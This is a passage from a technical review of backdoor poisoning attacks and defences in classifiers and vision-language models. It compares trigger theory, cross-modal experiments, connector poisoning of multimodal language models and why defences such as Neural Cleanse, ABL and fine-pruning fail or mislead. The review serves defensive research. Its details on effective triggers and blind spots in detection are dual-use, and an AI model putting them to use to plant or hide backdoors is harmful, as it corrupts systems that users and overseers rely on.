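where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs within a class, which records how much each value varies and which values vary together. If the trigger lies along a direction in which the data have standard deviation σ, its strength is simply α/σ.

In an invented example, each pixel of a 4×4 greyscale patch has a standard deviation of one unit, and any two pixels have a correlation of 0.9. Ignoring the rest of the image, a trigger that brightens all 16 pixels by one unit has a strength of about 1.05. A checkerboard trigger that brightens eight pixels and darkens the other eight by one unit has a strength of about 12.6, even though it covers the same area and changes each pixel by the same amount. The checkerboard is about 12 times as strong because patches of ordinary images often get brighter or darker as a whole but rarely form a checkerboard.

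The same reasoning suggests that a 7 kHz tone is a stronger trigger than its 2% share implies, since most of the energy in speech is at lower frequencies. After conversion into MFCCs, its share may be closer to 5%, because it affects four or five of the 98 frames.

An attacker can choose a rarer trigger word or add more words, but can't adjust the size of a single word. The effect of one word also depends on the model. If a model averages the embeddings of all 250 words in a review, replacing one word moves the average by only 1/250 of the difference between the old and new embeddings. A transformer can give one word far more weight than that. A trigger that makes up 0.4% of the review may therefore be weak for one model and strong for another.

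### When a backdoor is possible

The differences so far suggest that attacks and success rates need not carry over from images. The best argument that backdoors nevertheless share one mechanism comes from Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They study tasks with two classes and make these assumptions:

- Some model in the family that the learner can choose from classifies every input correctly.
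- The learner picks a model with as few training errors as possible.
- A trigger is any change to an input that leaves its true label the same.
- The attacker adds triggered examples with false labels to the clean training data.

They then define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a model can give arbitrary labels while its answers on normal data stay correct. Their main result is that a backdoor attack can meet their definition of success if and only if this capacity is at least one for the inputs that the allowed triggers can produce.

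For example, suppose each input has three coordinates and the third is always zero in normal data. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, so its third weight has no effect on normal data and could be anything. An attacker adds mislabelled examples in which the third coordinate is 1, and training sets the free weight so that these examples get the false label. More generally, if normal data occupy only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. When d is much larger than s, even a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker need not know much about the data.

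Manoj and Blum also give a case in which an attack is impossible. If the normal data fill, without gaps, a convex region that contains all possible inputs, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, because any change in how it classifies triggered inputs would also change how it classifies normal ones. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space.

A trigger can be any function that turns one input into another, so the definition covers inserting a character into text, mixing a cough into audio or shifting a sensor value, as well as altering an image. Manoj and Blum's opening example is a spam filter that learns to accept any email with a certain special character or an invisible pixel. In each modality, the attacker uses inputs that don't appear in normal data and on which the model can learn to give any answer. Large neural networks usually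 have many such inputs.

The assumption about labels is harder to meet outside images, though, because a trigger word or a shift in sensor readings may change the true class. The result also concerns whether an attack exists, not how well a particular attack works. The paper's only experiment on real data used MNIST and tested a way of detecting backdoors.

Manoj and Blum's theorem does say something about poisoning rates. The number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack depends on the complexity of the model family and on how reliable the attack must be, but not on the number of clean examples. A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 examples on CIFAR-10, 250 on the IMDb reviews and 1,200 on AG's News, because the training sets differ in size. Comparing modalities at the same rate may therefore give one attack nearly five times as many poisoned examples as another. (The theorem's actual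 number is of little use for neural networks. For a network with millions of weights it would probably exceed the whole CIFAR-10 training set, while Koffas and colleagues needed only 300 poisoned examples for a reliable dirty-label attack.)

### Which triggers are easiest to learn

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, ask which trigger works best if an attack is possible. They assume two classes, with inputs that become rarer with distance from the centre of their class. The inputs can be raw data or embeddings. The attacker adds the same vector to every poisoned training input and to the triggered inputs at test time. An attack counts as successful if, as the training set grows, the attacked model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as the errors on clean inputs of a model trained only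 on clean data.

In one theoretical analysis, a backdoor attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's magnitude and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. If each class follows a normal distribution, the best direction is the one in which the data vary least. The required magnitude then grows slowly with the number of training examples, n. Attacks succeed when the square of the magnitude is above some constant times ln n, and fail when it is below a smaller constant times ln n. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any magnitude in that direction will succeed.

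Results on MNIST, where the corners of the images are always dark, fit this theory. Wang and colleagues put a square patch in the bottom right corner and varied its brightness. At a pixel value of only 3 out of 255, the model gave the attacker's label to 91% of the triggered digits, although its accuracy on clean digits was only 89%. At a value of 30, both figures were 99%. On CIFAR-10, where corners vary, the model gave the attacker's label to 87% of triggered images at a value of 15 and 99% at a value of 30. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the corner.

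Outside images, the theory suggests triggers such as a tone in a nearly silent frequency band or a reading that breaks the usual relation between two sensor channels. Its predictions for text are less clear. An inserted word doesn't add the same vector to every input, because its effect on the model's internal representation depends on the surrounding words. Wang and colleagues' assumption can hold for embeddings, but researchers would have to check it for each model and trigger.

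Seddik and Seddik calculate how an attacker can trade trigger strength against the number of poisoned examples. Let π be the share of the source class that the attacker poisons. The success rate depends on π(αT)² for a model that can only adjust a linear rule, when π is small, and on π(αT)⁴ for a model that also learns a feature suited to the trigger. To use 100 times fewer poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the feature-learning model. By the linear formula, the checkerboard patch in the example above would need about 145 times fewer poisoned examples than the uniform one.

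Their formula for T agrees with Wang and colleagues that low-variance directions are the easiest to plant a trigger along, although they write the opposite and ran their tests with the highest-variance direction. Those tests are also weaker evidence about real data than they look, because for the model in their theory they used 10,000 artificial examples drawn from normal distributions with the same means and covariances as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did find the same gap in a neural network with and without feature learning.

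The same theory gives a precise version of the problem with triggers that change the right answer. Without any poisoning, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class is

$$\Phi(-S - \alpha T \rho)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the classes are, and ρ measures whether the trigger points away from the target class (positive) or towards it (negative). With S = 1.5, the model is about 93% accurate. A trigger unrelated to the classes has ρ = 0, and about 7% of triggered inputs get the target label by mistake. If the trigger has strength 3 and points partly towards the target class, with ρ = −0.5, 50% do. Seddik and Seddik don't count this effect as a backdoor. Corner patches probably have a ρ close to zero, but a shift of five features towards their normal values may not.

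A stronger trigger isn't always better for the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the trigger's strength at test time and vary only its strength α in training. For a linear classifier trained with squared loss, they show that the weight the model gives to the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The weight rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. A very strong training trigger is so easy to detect that the model needs only a small weight for it, and this small weight isn't enough to change the answer when a weaker trigger appears later. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network that told airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with a 2×2 patch and 5% poisoning. They also found that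 low-variance directions worked best.

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, so this doesn't contradict their results. Whether the two strengths match could matter a great deal for sound, because an attacker might mix a loud tone into training files but later have to play it through a small speaker across a room, so that it reaches the microphone much more faintly. Under Flynn and colleagues' theory, a quieter tone in the training files might then work better, but they tested the theory only on CIFAR-10 and artificial data.

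## Experiments that run the same attack on images, text and sound

A network with spare capacity can probably learn a trigger in any kind of data, but 300 poisoned examples may not be enough for speech even if they are enough for photographs. Koffas and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running the same two attacks on images, text and speech. Their early controlled comparison used networks that are tiny by current standards.

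The two attacks were the dirty-label attack from BadNets and the plain clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to examples of the target class. In both, the attacker could alter a small part of the training data but knew nothing about the network or how its owner would train it.

### The design

| Dataset | Networks | Trigger | Poisoned training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST | STRIPNet, ResNet-9 | Square of random pixels, 4×4 to 12×12 | 25 to 850 of 50,000 (0.05% to 1.7%) |
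| AG News | Simple text network, GloVe network | One to four words | 250 to 1,000 of 96,000 (0.26% to 1.04%) |
| IMDb | Simple text network, GloVe network | One to four words | 50 to 200 of 20,000 (0.25% to 1%) |
| Speech Commands, 10 words | CNN, LSTM | 7 kHz tone, 20 to 80 ms | 50 to 200 of about 13,600 (0.4% to 1.5%) |
| Speech Commands, 30 words | CNN, LSTM | 7 kHz tone, 20 to 80 ms | 137 to 547 of about 37,300 (0.4% to 1.5%) |

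STRIPNet is a small convolutional network (CNN), and ResNet-9 is a larger one. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and keeps information from earlier steps. The simple text network learns its own embedding of 16 numbers for each word, while the other text network starts from GloVe, a set of embeddings already trained on six billion words.

Koffas and colleagues placed the image trigger near the middle of one of the four edges, and the text and speech triggers at the beginning, middle or end. They ran each image experiment twice, for a total of 768 runs. Two runs per experiment give little information about how much a result varies by chance. They do not report how many times they ran the text and speech experiments.

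They also attacked models that classify graphs, such as molecules and citation networks. Those experiments used different attacks, and their main results required poisoning 15% or 20% of the training data, so they are hard to compare with the rest.

### What held for all three kinds of data

The dirty-label attack needed few poisoned examples. On both image datasets, 300 poisoned images (0.6%) were enough for an ASR of 100% with every network and trigger size Koffas and colleagues tested. With only 25 images, the ASR depended on the trigger's size and position, and ResNet-9 was easier to attack than STRIPNet. On the ten-word speech task, the CNN predicted the attacker's chosen label almost every time after training on 100 poisoned recordings.

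The attacks had little effect on accuracy on clean inputs. The largest drop in text was about 0.6 percentage points, and on the ten-word speech task the backdoored networks were slightly more accurate on average than the clean ones.

In images, text and speech, the attack's success rate generally rose with the poisoning rate and the size of the trigger. These gains shrank once the attack was already strong. For example, in the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of poisoned images from 575 to 850 made no noticeable difference with a 12×12 trigger but still raised the success rate with a 4×4 one.

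The LSTM results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters separately from their share. The attack on the LSTM worked better with 30 words than with 10 at the same poisoning rates. Koffas and colleagues suspect the absolute number was responsible, since the larger dataset contained almost three times as many poisoned recordings at each rate. Manoj and Blum's theorem would lead one to expect this, though the larger task also had more classes and more clean recordings.

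### What differed

Trigger position made little difference in the image experiments. In speech it made no difference for the CNN, but the LSTM learned the tone best when it was placed at the end of the recording. Koffas and colleagues guess that many of the spoken words fall in the second half of the one-second clips, which would make the LSTM focus on that half. But the CNN trained on the same clips, so word position can't be the whole explanation.

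The effect of trigger position also differed between the text networks. The GloVe network was easier to attack with the trigger at the end, especially at low poisoning rates. For the simple network, position didn't matter on AG News, and on IMDb the attack worked worst with the trigger at the end.

The simple text network also resisted the attack better than any of the image networks, and its ASR never rose above 80%, even with false labels. The network's design explains this better than the idea that text is harder to backdoor than images. Just before its output, the network averages over all the words in the text, so a four-word trigger has to shift an average over as many as 250 words. Koffas and colleagues found that attack success rose roughly linearly with the number of trigger words, as this explanation would predict.

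Although they call it a CNN, it may contain no convolutions at all. They took it from a public tutorial, and Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, list the layers of a network from the same tutorial: an embedding, an average and one output layer, with some dropout in between. Such a network can't register word order. If the 2023 network has the same layers, its poor result with triggers at the end of IMDb reviews must come from the preprocessing, perhaps because the software cut long reviews at 250 words. (That leaves a puzzle, because the GloVe network did best with the trigger at the end of the same reviews.)

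### The clean-label claim as a test case

Turner and colleagues tested the plain clean-label attack only on CIFAR-10 and found that it mostly fails. Koffas and colleagues repeated the test on all their image, text and speech datasets.

The table shows their results, the clean accuracy of each pair of networks (in the same order as in the design table), and the largest share of the target class that the attack altered. The shares are calculated as if all classes were the same size, which is only roughly true for speech.

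| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Largest share of target class | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85%, 90% | 17% | Much better than on Fashion-MNIST |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94%, 94% | 17% | Weak |
| AG News | 91%, 90% | 4% | Weak, especially with GloVe |
| IMDb | 87%, 84% | 2% | Better than on AG News |
| Speech, 10 words | 95%, 89% | 15% | Failed |
| Speech, 30 words | 95%, 91% | 44% | Failed, with slight gains for the CNN |

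Koffas and colleagues explain most of these differences by how easily a network can learn the classes from features other than the trigger. News articles are short, and most of their words point to the topic, so a network can learn "sports" without the trigger. Film reviews are longer, and only a few of their words express the verdict. Similarly, they assume that the classes in Fashion-MNIST have distinctive features that a CNN learns easily. They add that CIFAR-10 images have three colour channels, so the same trigger square contains more information than it would in a greyscale image.

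This extends Turner and colleagues' explanation to new data, and the accuracy figures partly support it. If high accuracy means that a dataset's ordinary features are easy to learn, the clean-label attack should do worse on datasets with high accuracy, and it does in both the image pair and the text pair.

The speech results don't fit as well. The LSTM's accuracy was about 90%, close to ResNet-9's on CIFAR-10, yet the attack failed. The slight gains on the 30-word task came with the CNN, the more accurate network. The attack didn't lack poisoned examples either, since up to 44% of an average class carried the tone. The tone may have been too short, as it lasted at most 80 milliseconds, or 8% of a recording, while the largest square covered 14% of a CIFAR-10 image. Koffas and colleagues think a longer tone might work without more poisoned recordings, but say this needs testing.

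The gap between the two image datasets may partly reflect the choice of target class. Koffas and colleagues used class number 5 in both, which in the usual numbering from zero means dogs in CIFAR-10 and sandals in Fashion-MNIST. Dogs are easy to confuse with cats, while sandals look quite unlike most other clothing. Turner and colleagues had tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes and found clear differences between them. The colour explanation is also untested, though a greyscale copy of CIFAR-10 would be enough to check it.

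In the text comparison, Koffas and colleagues' attack success rate may include test inputs that already belong to the target class. If it does, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 50% on IMDb, which has two classes, and 25% on AG News, which has four. This alone could explain some of IMDb's apparent vulnerability. A trigger-only rate for each dataset would have shown whether it does.

Koffas and colleagues also tried only the plain version of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on text and speech, so its failure on speech doesn't show that speech systems are safe from clean-label attacks. Their summary of the earlier claim, that the clean-label attack is "not very effective", applies only to this plain version, which was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues' perturbed version exceeded 50% ASR on half of the CIFAR-10 classes with only 75 poisoned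 images, or 1.5% of the class.

Turner and colleagues had other evidence for their explanation besides the failed baseline. During training, the network fitted the poisoned images well with the trigger but poorly once they removed it, so it was relying on the trigger for those images. In another test, they added random noise to the poisoned images instead of a computed perturbation. A little noise tended to help the attack, but a lot of noise hurt it. They suggest that very noisy images contain few ordinary features, so the network never learns to rely on the trigger over the features of a normal picture. All of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

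Koffas and colleagues' better result on CIFAR-10 does not contradict the original finding, because the largest square in their retest has 16 times the area of Turner and colleagues' 3×3 trigger. Together, the two studies suggest that the plain clean-label attack is weak with a small trigger and can work with a large one, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Separating the data from the network

Koffas and colleagues used different networks for each kind of data. Their image and speech experiments also differed in the number of classes, the trigger, the poisoning rates and the preprocessing. Any of these changes could have produced the differences they found.

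A year earlier, Koffas, Picek and Conti had come closer to isolating the effect of the network. They trained two versions of each of their networks for speech, film reviews and CIFAR-10 images. One version kept the positions of the features it detected, while the other averaged over those positions, a step called global average pooling. They ran every experiment ten times and moved the trigger between training and testing.

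For a large speech CNN, this change decided whether position mattered. Without averaging, the backdoor worked only if the tone was in the same place as in training. With averaging, it worked in every position they tried. For a smaller speech CNN on the 30-word task, averaging stopped the attack altogether, even when the tone stayed where it was. (The change also removed 92% of that network's parameters, so its capacity may be the real cause.)

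One of their text networks showed the same trade-off. Averaging made the trigger almost equally effective wherever it appeared but kept the ASR at or below 65%. Training past their usual stopping point raised the ASR to as much as 85%. Another network, tested on the same film reviews, picks out the strongest phrases of three to five words in a review, and it usually detected their five-word trigger in any position.

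These results suggest that the 80% ceiling in the 2023 study is a property of one network. An older experiment on text also suggests this. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) reports a highest success rate of about 95% with 100 poisoned samples (a 1% poisoning rate), and above 96% once the poisoning rate exceeded 2%. However, it used trigger sentences of 5 to 15 words, so both the trigger and the network differed from those in the 2023 study.

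The 2022 experiments also qualify the finding that position hardly matters for images. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was above 90% only when the square appeared in the same place in training and testing, and was at most 33% otherwise. An attacker can therefore choose almost any of the tested positions, but has to use the same one in both stages.

### Differences as large within images

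*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) found that backdoor results vary considerably even among image classifiers, which is evidence against modality being the main influence. The team, which included all five researchers from the cross-domain study, reports training 11,120 backdoored classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, repeating each experiment five times. They used four well-known networks pretrained on other photographs.

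The trigger's position mattered a great deal. Small triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 worked better in the corners than in the centre. On TinyImageNet, triggers worked in the centre but usually had an ASR of around 0% in a corner. Abad and colleagues think this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. The cross-domain study had tried only positions near the edges, so it could easily have missed such an effect.

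The choice of network mattered as much. When Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older CNN, its ASR was near zero, while the other three networks learned the backdoor under much the same restriction. The researchers suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, plays a part, but they aren't sure. Small changes to the trigger could also have a large effect. In one CIFAR-10 setting with a poisoning rate of 1%, widening the square trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

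The two studies disagree about which setting matters most. Koffas and colleagues call the poisoning rate the most influential setting in every kind of data they tried, while Abad and colleagues found that trigger size mattered more. Each team tested only a few sizes and rates, so its ranking depends heavily on the range of values it chose.

### Several kinds of data in one model

A model that accepts both pictures and text allows a fairer comparison, because both triggers can go into the same model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. In one of its tests, the attacker wants the model to refuse to answer whenever the trigger appears:

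| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Text, BadNets style | 100% | 99.9% |
| Image patch, BadNets style | 0% | 5.2% |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 97.3% | 64.3% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the text trigger beat the patch by 100 points, but the blended pattern, which is also an image trigger, beat the patch by 97. Comparing the text trigger with the patch alone would therefore make text look far more vulnerable than images, even though the two image triggers differed by almost as much.

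These results reverse those of the 2023 experiments, where a small patch on an image gave a perfect score and text was the harder case. Here the text trigger works reliably and the patch fails. The ranking of modalities can evidently reverse from one generation of models to another.

Even this comparison doesn't hold everything else equal, because text goes more or less directly into the language model, while an image first passes through a separate vision network and a layer that translates its output. Patches scored low here, but a different attack, tested in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), remained effective with patches of four sizes in six positions, including the centre and a random place.

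*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025) tested backdoored vision-language models on data that differed from the training data. The BadNets attack succeeded only about 32% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the paper's own attack, which was designed for such shifts.

In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked models in which an encoder turns images, audio or text into a shared representation and a small connector passes this to a language model. They poisoned only the connector, using one example from a single modality and 49 variants of it. This tied one region of the shared representation to the attacker's chosen output.

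The attacker then computes a small change to an input that moves its representation into that region. On two of the models, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, this succeeded up to 99.9% of the time when the input was in the same modality as the poisoned example, and more than 95% of the time in most tests with a different modality. A backdoor planted through one modality could therefore be triggered through another.

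Unlike an attacker using a fixed patch or beep, the attacker here needs a copy of the encoder and has to compute a perturbation for each kind of input. The high figures therefore don't show that a model would learn a simple tone as easily as a simple patch, but they are a reason to expect attacks to carry over more in models with a shared representation than in the separate classifiers of 2023.

### From shared weaknesses to shared defences

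Koffas and colleagues conclude that attacks in the different domains are similar enough to help researchers design "more generic defenses". They tested no defences, so this is a hope based on how the attacks behaved.

Their most promising lead is overfitting. They believe that backdoors are easier to plant in models that can memorise small parts of their training data, and that models which generalise well are more resistant. The rise in the text network's ASR from 65% to 85% with longer training supports this. Methods that discourage memorising might therefore help with any kind of data, although even a 65% ASR is a serious problem for most systems. These methods may also reduce accuracy, since the version of the weak speech CNN that resisted the attack on the 30-word task lost more than two points of clean accuracy.

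In another paper titled *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), including Koffas, Tajalli and Picek, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that evaluation methods differ so much that the defences are hard to compare fairly, and changing the type of data adds to this difficulty.

Koffas and colleagues describe their experiments as "far from exhaustive" and ask readers to treat the findings as indications. That caution seems right for the finding that different kinds of data can behave differently, and it applies even more to any ranking of which kind is easiest to attack.

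## Experiments that move image defences to text and sound

Yu and colleagues tested whether defences, as well as attacks, carry over from images to other kinds of data. They took seven defences best known from image research and ran as many of them as they could on audio and text too.

### How the seven defences work

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender mixes a suspect input with N clean ones and looks at the model's answers to the N mixtures. For a normal input, the answers change with whatever the defender mixes in, while a strong trigger keeps producing the target label. STRIP measures this with the average entropy

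$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where p_{n,i} is the probability that the model gives to class i for mixture n. With two classes, an undecided model scores 1 and a model that is 99% certain scores 0.08. The defender rejects any input that scores below a threshold chosen on clean inputs.

Averaging two photographs gives a picture that contains both, and adding two recordings has much the same effect. Sentences can't be averaged, so a text version of STRIP has to replace or insert words instead, and a replacement may delete the trigger.

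Activation clustering looks for poisoned training examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every example, and splits the examples of each label into two clusters. In the target class, one cluster should hold the genuine examples and the other the triggered ones, because the network uses different features to classify them. The method can be applied to any network that produces one vector per input, but a class may also split for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as differences between men's and women's voices saying the same command.

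The defender then has to decide which cluster is poisoned, and commonly picks the smaller one. Whether this makes sense depends on the number of classes. Suppose an attacker poisons a random 10% of a dataset with equally large classes. Poisoned examples then make up 18% of the target label if there are two classes, 53% if there are ten and 80% if there are 35. Speech Commands has 35 classes, one per word, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one.

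Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) works during training and relies on networks learning a trigger faster than they learn ordinary content. After a few rounds of training, the defender sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest error, on the theory that most of them are poisoned. Later the network trains to do well on the rest and badly on the ones set aside:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{rest}}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{aside}}}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

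Here ℓ is the error on one example and θ is the network's weights. The assumption about speed is plausible for an image network that starts from random weights. But BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, may learn to tell positive from negative reviews almost immediately, which would leave little difference in speed to exploit. If the defender sets aside the wrong examples, the second term trains the network to get ordinary inputs wrong.

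Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean data, in the hope that the weights behind the backdoor will change. It needs trustworthy data but doesn't rely on anything specific to images.

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the channels (outputs of individual convolutional filters) that respond least, and then fine-tunes what remains. The method assumes that some channels respond mainly to the trigger and only weakly to clean inputs.

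Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no data at all. From the weights alone, it calculates an upper limit σ_k on how strongly channel k can react to a small change in its input. It deletes the channel if

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these limits within the layer, and u is a setting that the defender picks. The reasoning is that a small patch can only flip an answer if some channel amplifies it. That fits a faint pattern on an image better than a new word in a sentence, which isn't a small change to begin with.

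Fine-pruning and CLP also depend on the architecture. Yu and colleagues implemented both through the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using averages over a batch of examples. Many convolutional networks have these layers, but BERT doesn't because it normalises each example separately.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the pattern covers each pixel. For a candidate target class t, it searches for

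$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sum pushes the model to answer t for every clean image x, and the last term keeps the mask small. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the same two goals, with gradient descent as the search method. The defender repeats the search for every class. Turning all pictures into birds normally takes a large mask, so a class that needs only a few pixels is suspicious.

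The formula assumes that the input has a fixed size, that pixel 17 is in the same place in every image, and that every value can change by small amounts. Sentences break all three assumptions. Recordings satisfy the third, and they also satisfy the first two if the software cuts or pads them to equal length. However, a quiet hum lasting the whole recording would need a large mask.

There is also a problem with two-class tasks. Neural Cleanse usually decides whether a mask is unusually small with the index

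$$a_t = \frac{\left|\lVert m_t\rVert_1 - \text{median}\right|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the masks' sizes from their median, and it flags values above 2. With only two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is 1/1.4826 = 0.67 for each of them, however small one mask is. The standard test could therefore never flag a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, even if someone solved the problem of discrete words.

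### The BackdoorMBTI results

Yu and colleagues used one dataset and one network for each kind of data: CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the film-review sentences of SST-2 with BERT, and Speech Commands with a small convolutional network. They poisoned 10% of the training data and ran four attacks on each dataset. They repeated the experiments with random noise in the data and with 25% of the labels wrong.

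Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% in all 36 cases. The table shows results for the defences that produce a repaired model, using a simple attack for each kind of data and no added noise. Each cell gives accuracy on clean inputs, then ASR.

| Defence | Images, BadNets | Sound, Blend | Text, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1%, 94.9% | 89.6%, 95.6% | 85.8%, 99.8% |
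| ABL | 54.1%, 0.0% | 81.1%, 93.5% | 49.0%, 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4%, 3.5% | 91.0%, 0.3% | 79.6%, 17.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 70.2%, 2.4% | 71.9%, 1.3% | 50.9%, 0.0% |
| CLP | 39.6%, 13.4% | 89.6%, 95.6% | No result |
| Neural Cleanse | 48.9%, 0.1% | No result | No result |

Taking accuracy into account changes most of the conclusions that the success rates suggest. Judged by success rates alone, ABL seems to work perfectly on images and fail elsewhere, fine-pruning seems to work everywhere, and fine-tuning seems much weaker on text.

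SST-2 has two classes of nearly equal size, so 51% accuracy is close to chance. Fine-pruned BERT had an accuracy of 50.92% in 11 of its 12 runs and 49.08% in the other. These two figures add up to exactly 100%, as one would expect if the model labels every sentence positive in some runs and negative in others. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if the label it always gives is the attacker's target, and 0% otherwise. Both values appear in the fine-pruning results for BadNets on text. Neither measures whether the backdoor survived, because the model no longer works as a classifier.

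ABL's 100% on text probably has the same cause, since BERT's accuracy there was 49.0%. In each of the other three attacks on text, ABL's ASR was identical to two decimal places whether the data were normal, noisy or mislabelled (33.17% three times, for example). Three separately trained models are unlikely to agree that closely.

ABL's failure on sound looks more real. With the Blend attack, the network kept 81.1% accuracy but still gave the attacker's label to 93.5% of triggered recordings. In the version with noisy data, the ASR was almost zero but accuracy fell to 27.8%, so ABL either left the backdoor in place or badly damaged the classifier.

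Even on images, where Yu and colleagues write that ABL does exceptionally well, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 54.1% with BadNets, and to about 25% with two of the other attacks. The network may also have reached an ASR of 0% by never predicting the target class. It would then get every image of that class wrong, and with BadNets its accuracy on the other nine classes would be 54.1% ÷ 0.9 = 60.1%. This is close to the 61.2% measured on triggered images from those nine classes. For SSBA, an image attack that hides a different pattern in each picture, the same calculation gives 65.4%, and the measured figure was 66.9%. Measuring ABL's accuracy on each class would settle whether the network ever predicts the target class.

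### How low a success rate can go

Fine-tuning is the only defence in the table that kept a working classifier for all three kinds of data. Its ASR of 17.8% on text looks far worse than 3.5% on images and 0.3% on sound, but a model without any backdoor makes mistakes too, and some of those mistakes land on the target class by chance. If a model spreads its mistakes evenly over K classes, the share of inputs that get the target label by accident is

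$$\frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{K - 1}$$

| | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Classes | Expected by accident | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, BadNets | 78.4% | 10 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Sound, Blend | 91.0% | 35 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Text, BadNets | 79.6% | 2 | 20.4% | 17.8% |

So fine-tuning probably removed nearly all of these three backdoors, and the large gap between text and sound comes mostly from the number of classes. But accuracy fell by about six points on text, while it rose slightly for images and sound.

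Some backdoors were harder to remove. After fine-tuning, the ASR was still 49.8% for LWP, a text attack that also tampers with the network's early layers, compared with about 22% expected from accidental errors. For DABA, an attack on sound, it was 31.4%, compared with an expected 0.3%. On images, WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, kept an ASR of 9% with normal data but 63% with noisy data. The table has one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so that jump could be an effect of noise or a single unlucky run.

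A model with a low ASR can still misclassify triggered inputs. After fine-tuning, the GIS trigger, which changes the style of the whole recording, had an ASR of 1.6%, but the speech network classified only 17% of the GIS recordings correctly. It classified 85% correctly with the Blend trigger. The network may still carry some damage from the attack, or the GIS trigger may distort the recordings so much that no network trained on normal speech could recognise them. Running the triggered recordings through an unattacked network would distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't include this test.

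CLP had almost no effect on sound. In all 12 audio runs, accuracy and ASR stayed within about 0.02 percentage points of their original values, so it seems to have pruned next to nothing. This would happen if the network had no batch-normalisation layers and the software checked only those layers for channels to prune. Or perhaps no channel stood out enough to be pruned. On images, CLP's results ranged from an ASR of 2.5% with almost no loss of accuracy (SSBA) to no effect (WaNet with wrong labels), so they varied as much within images as between images and sound.

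Yu and colleagues expect Neural Cleanse to do as well on other data as on images because its basic idea applies to any type of data, but they have no results for it on text or sound. Its image results were not strong. In every run, accuracy fell from more than 74% to between 46% and 52% after the repair. In one run, the trigger it reconstructed did not cause misclassifications, so the repair had no working trigger to use.

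The final report of the TrojAI programme, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a measure that counts both kinds of failure:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

For BadNets on text, the combined score is 0.76 for fine-tuning and 0.59 for the collapsed fine-pruned model. This ranks the two correctly, but 0.59 is still high for a model that gives every sentence the same label. A ten-class image model that always gave the same wrong label would get about 0.13. Even a combined score therefore needs to be compared with chance before it is used across datasets.

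### Detectors that flag too much or too little

STRIP and activation clustering flag suspicious examples but don't repair the model, so the useful measures are recall (the share of poisoned examples they catch) and precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned).

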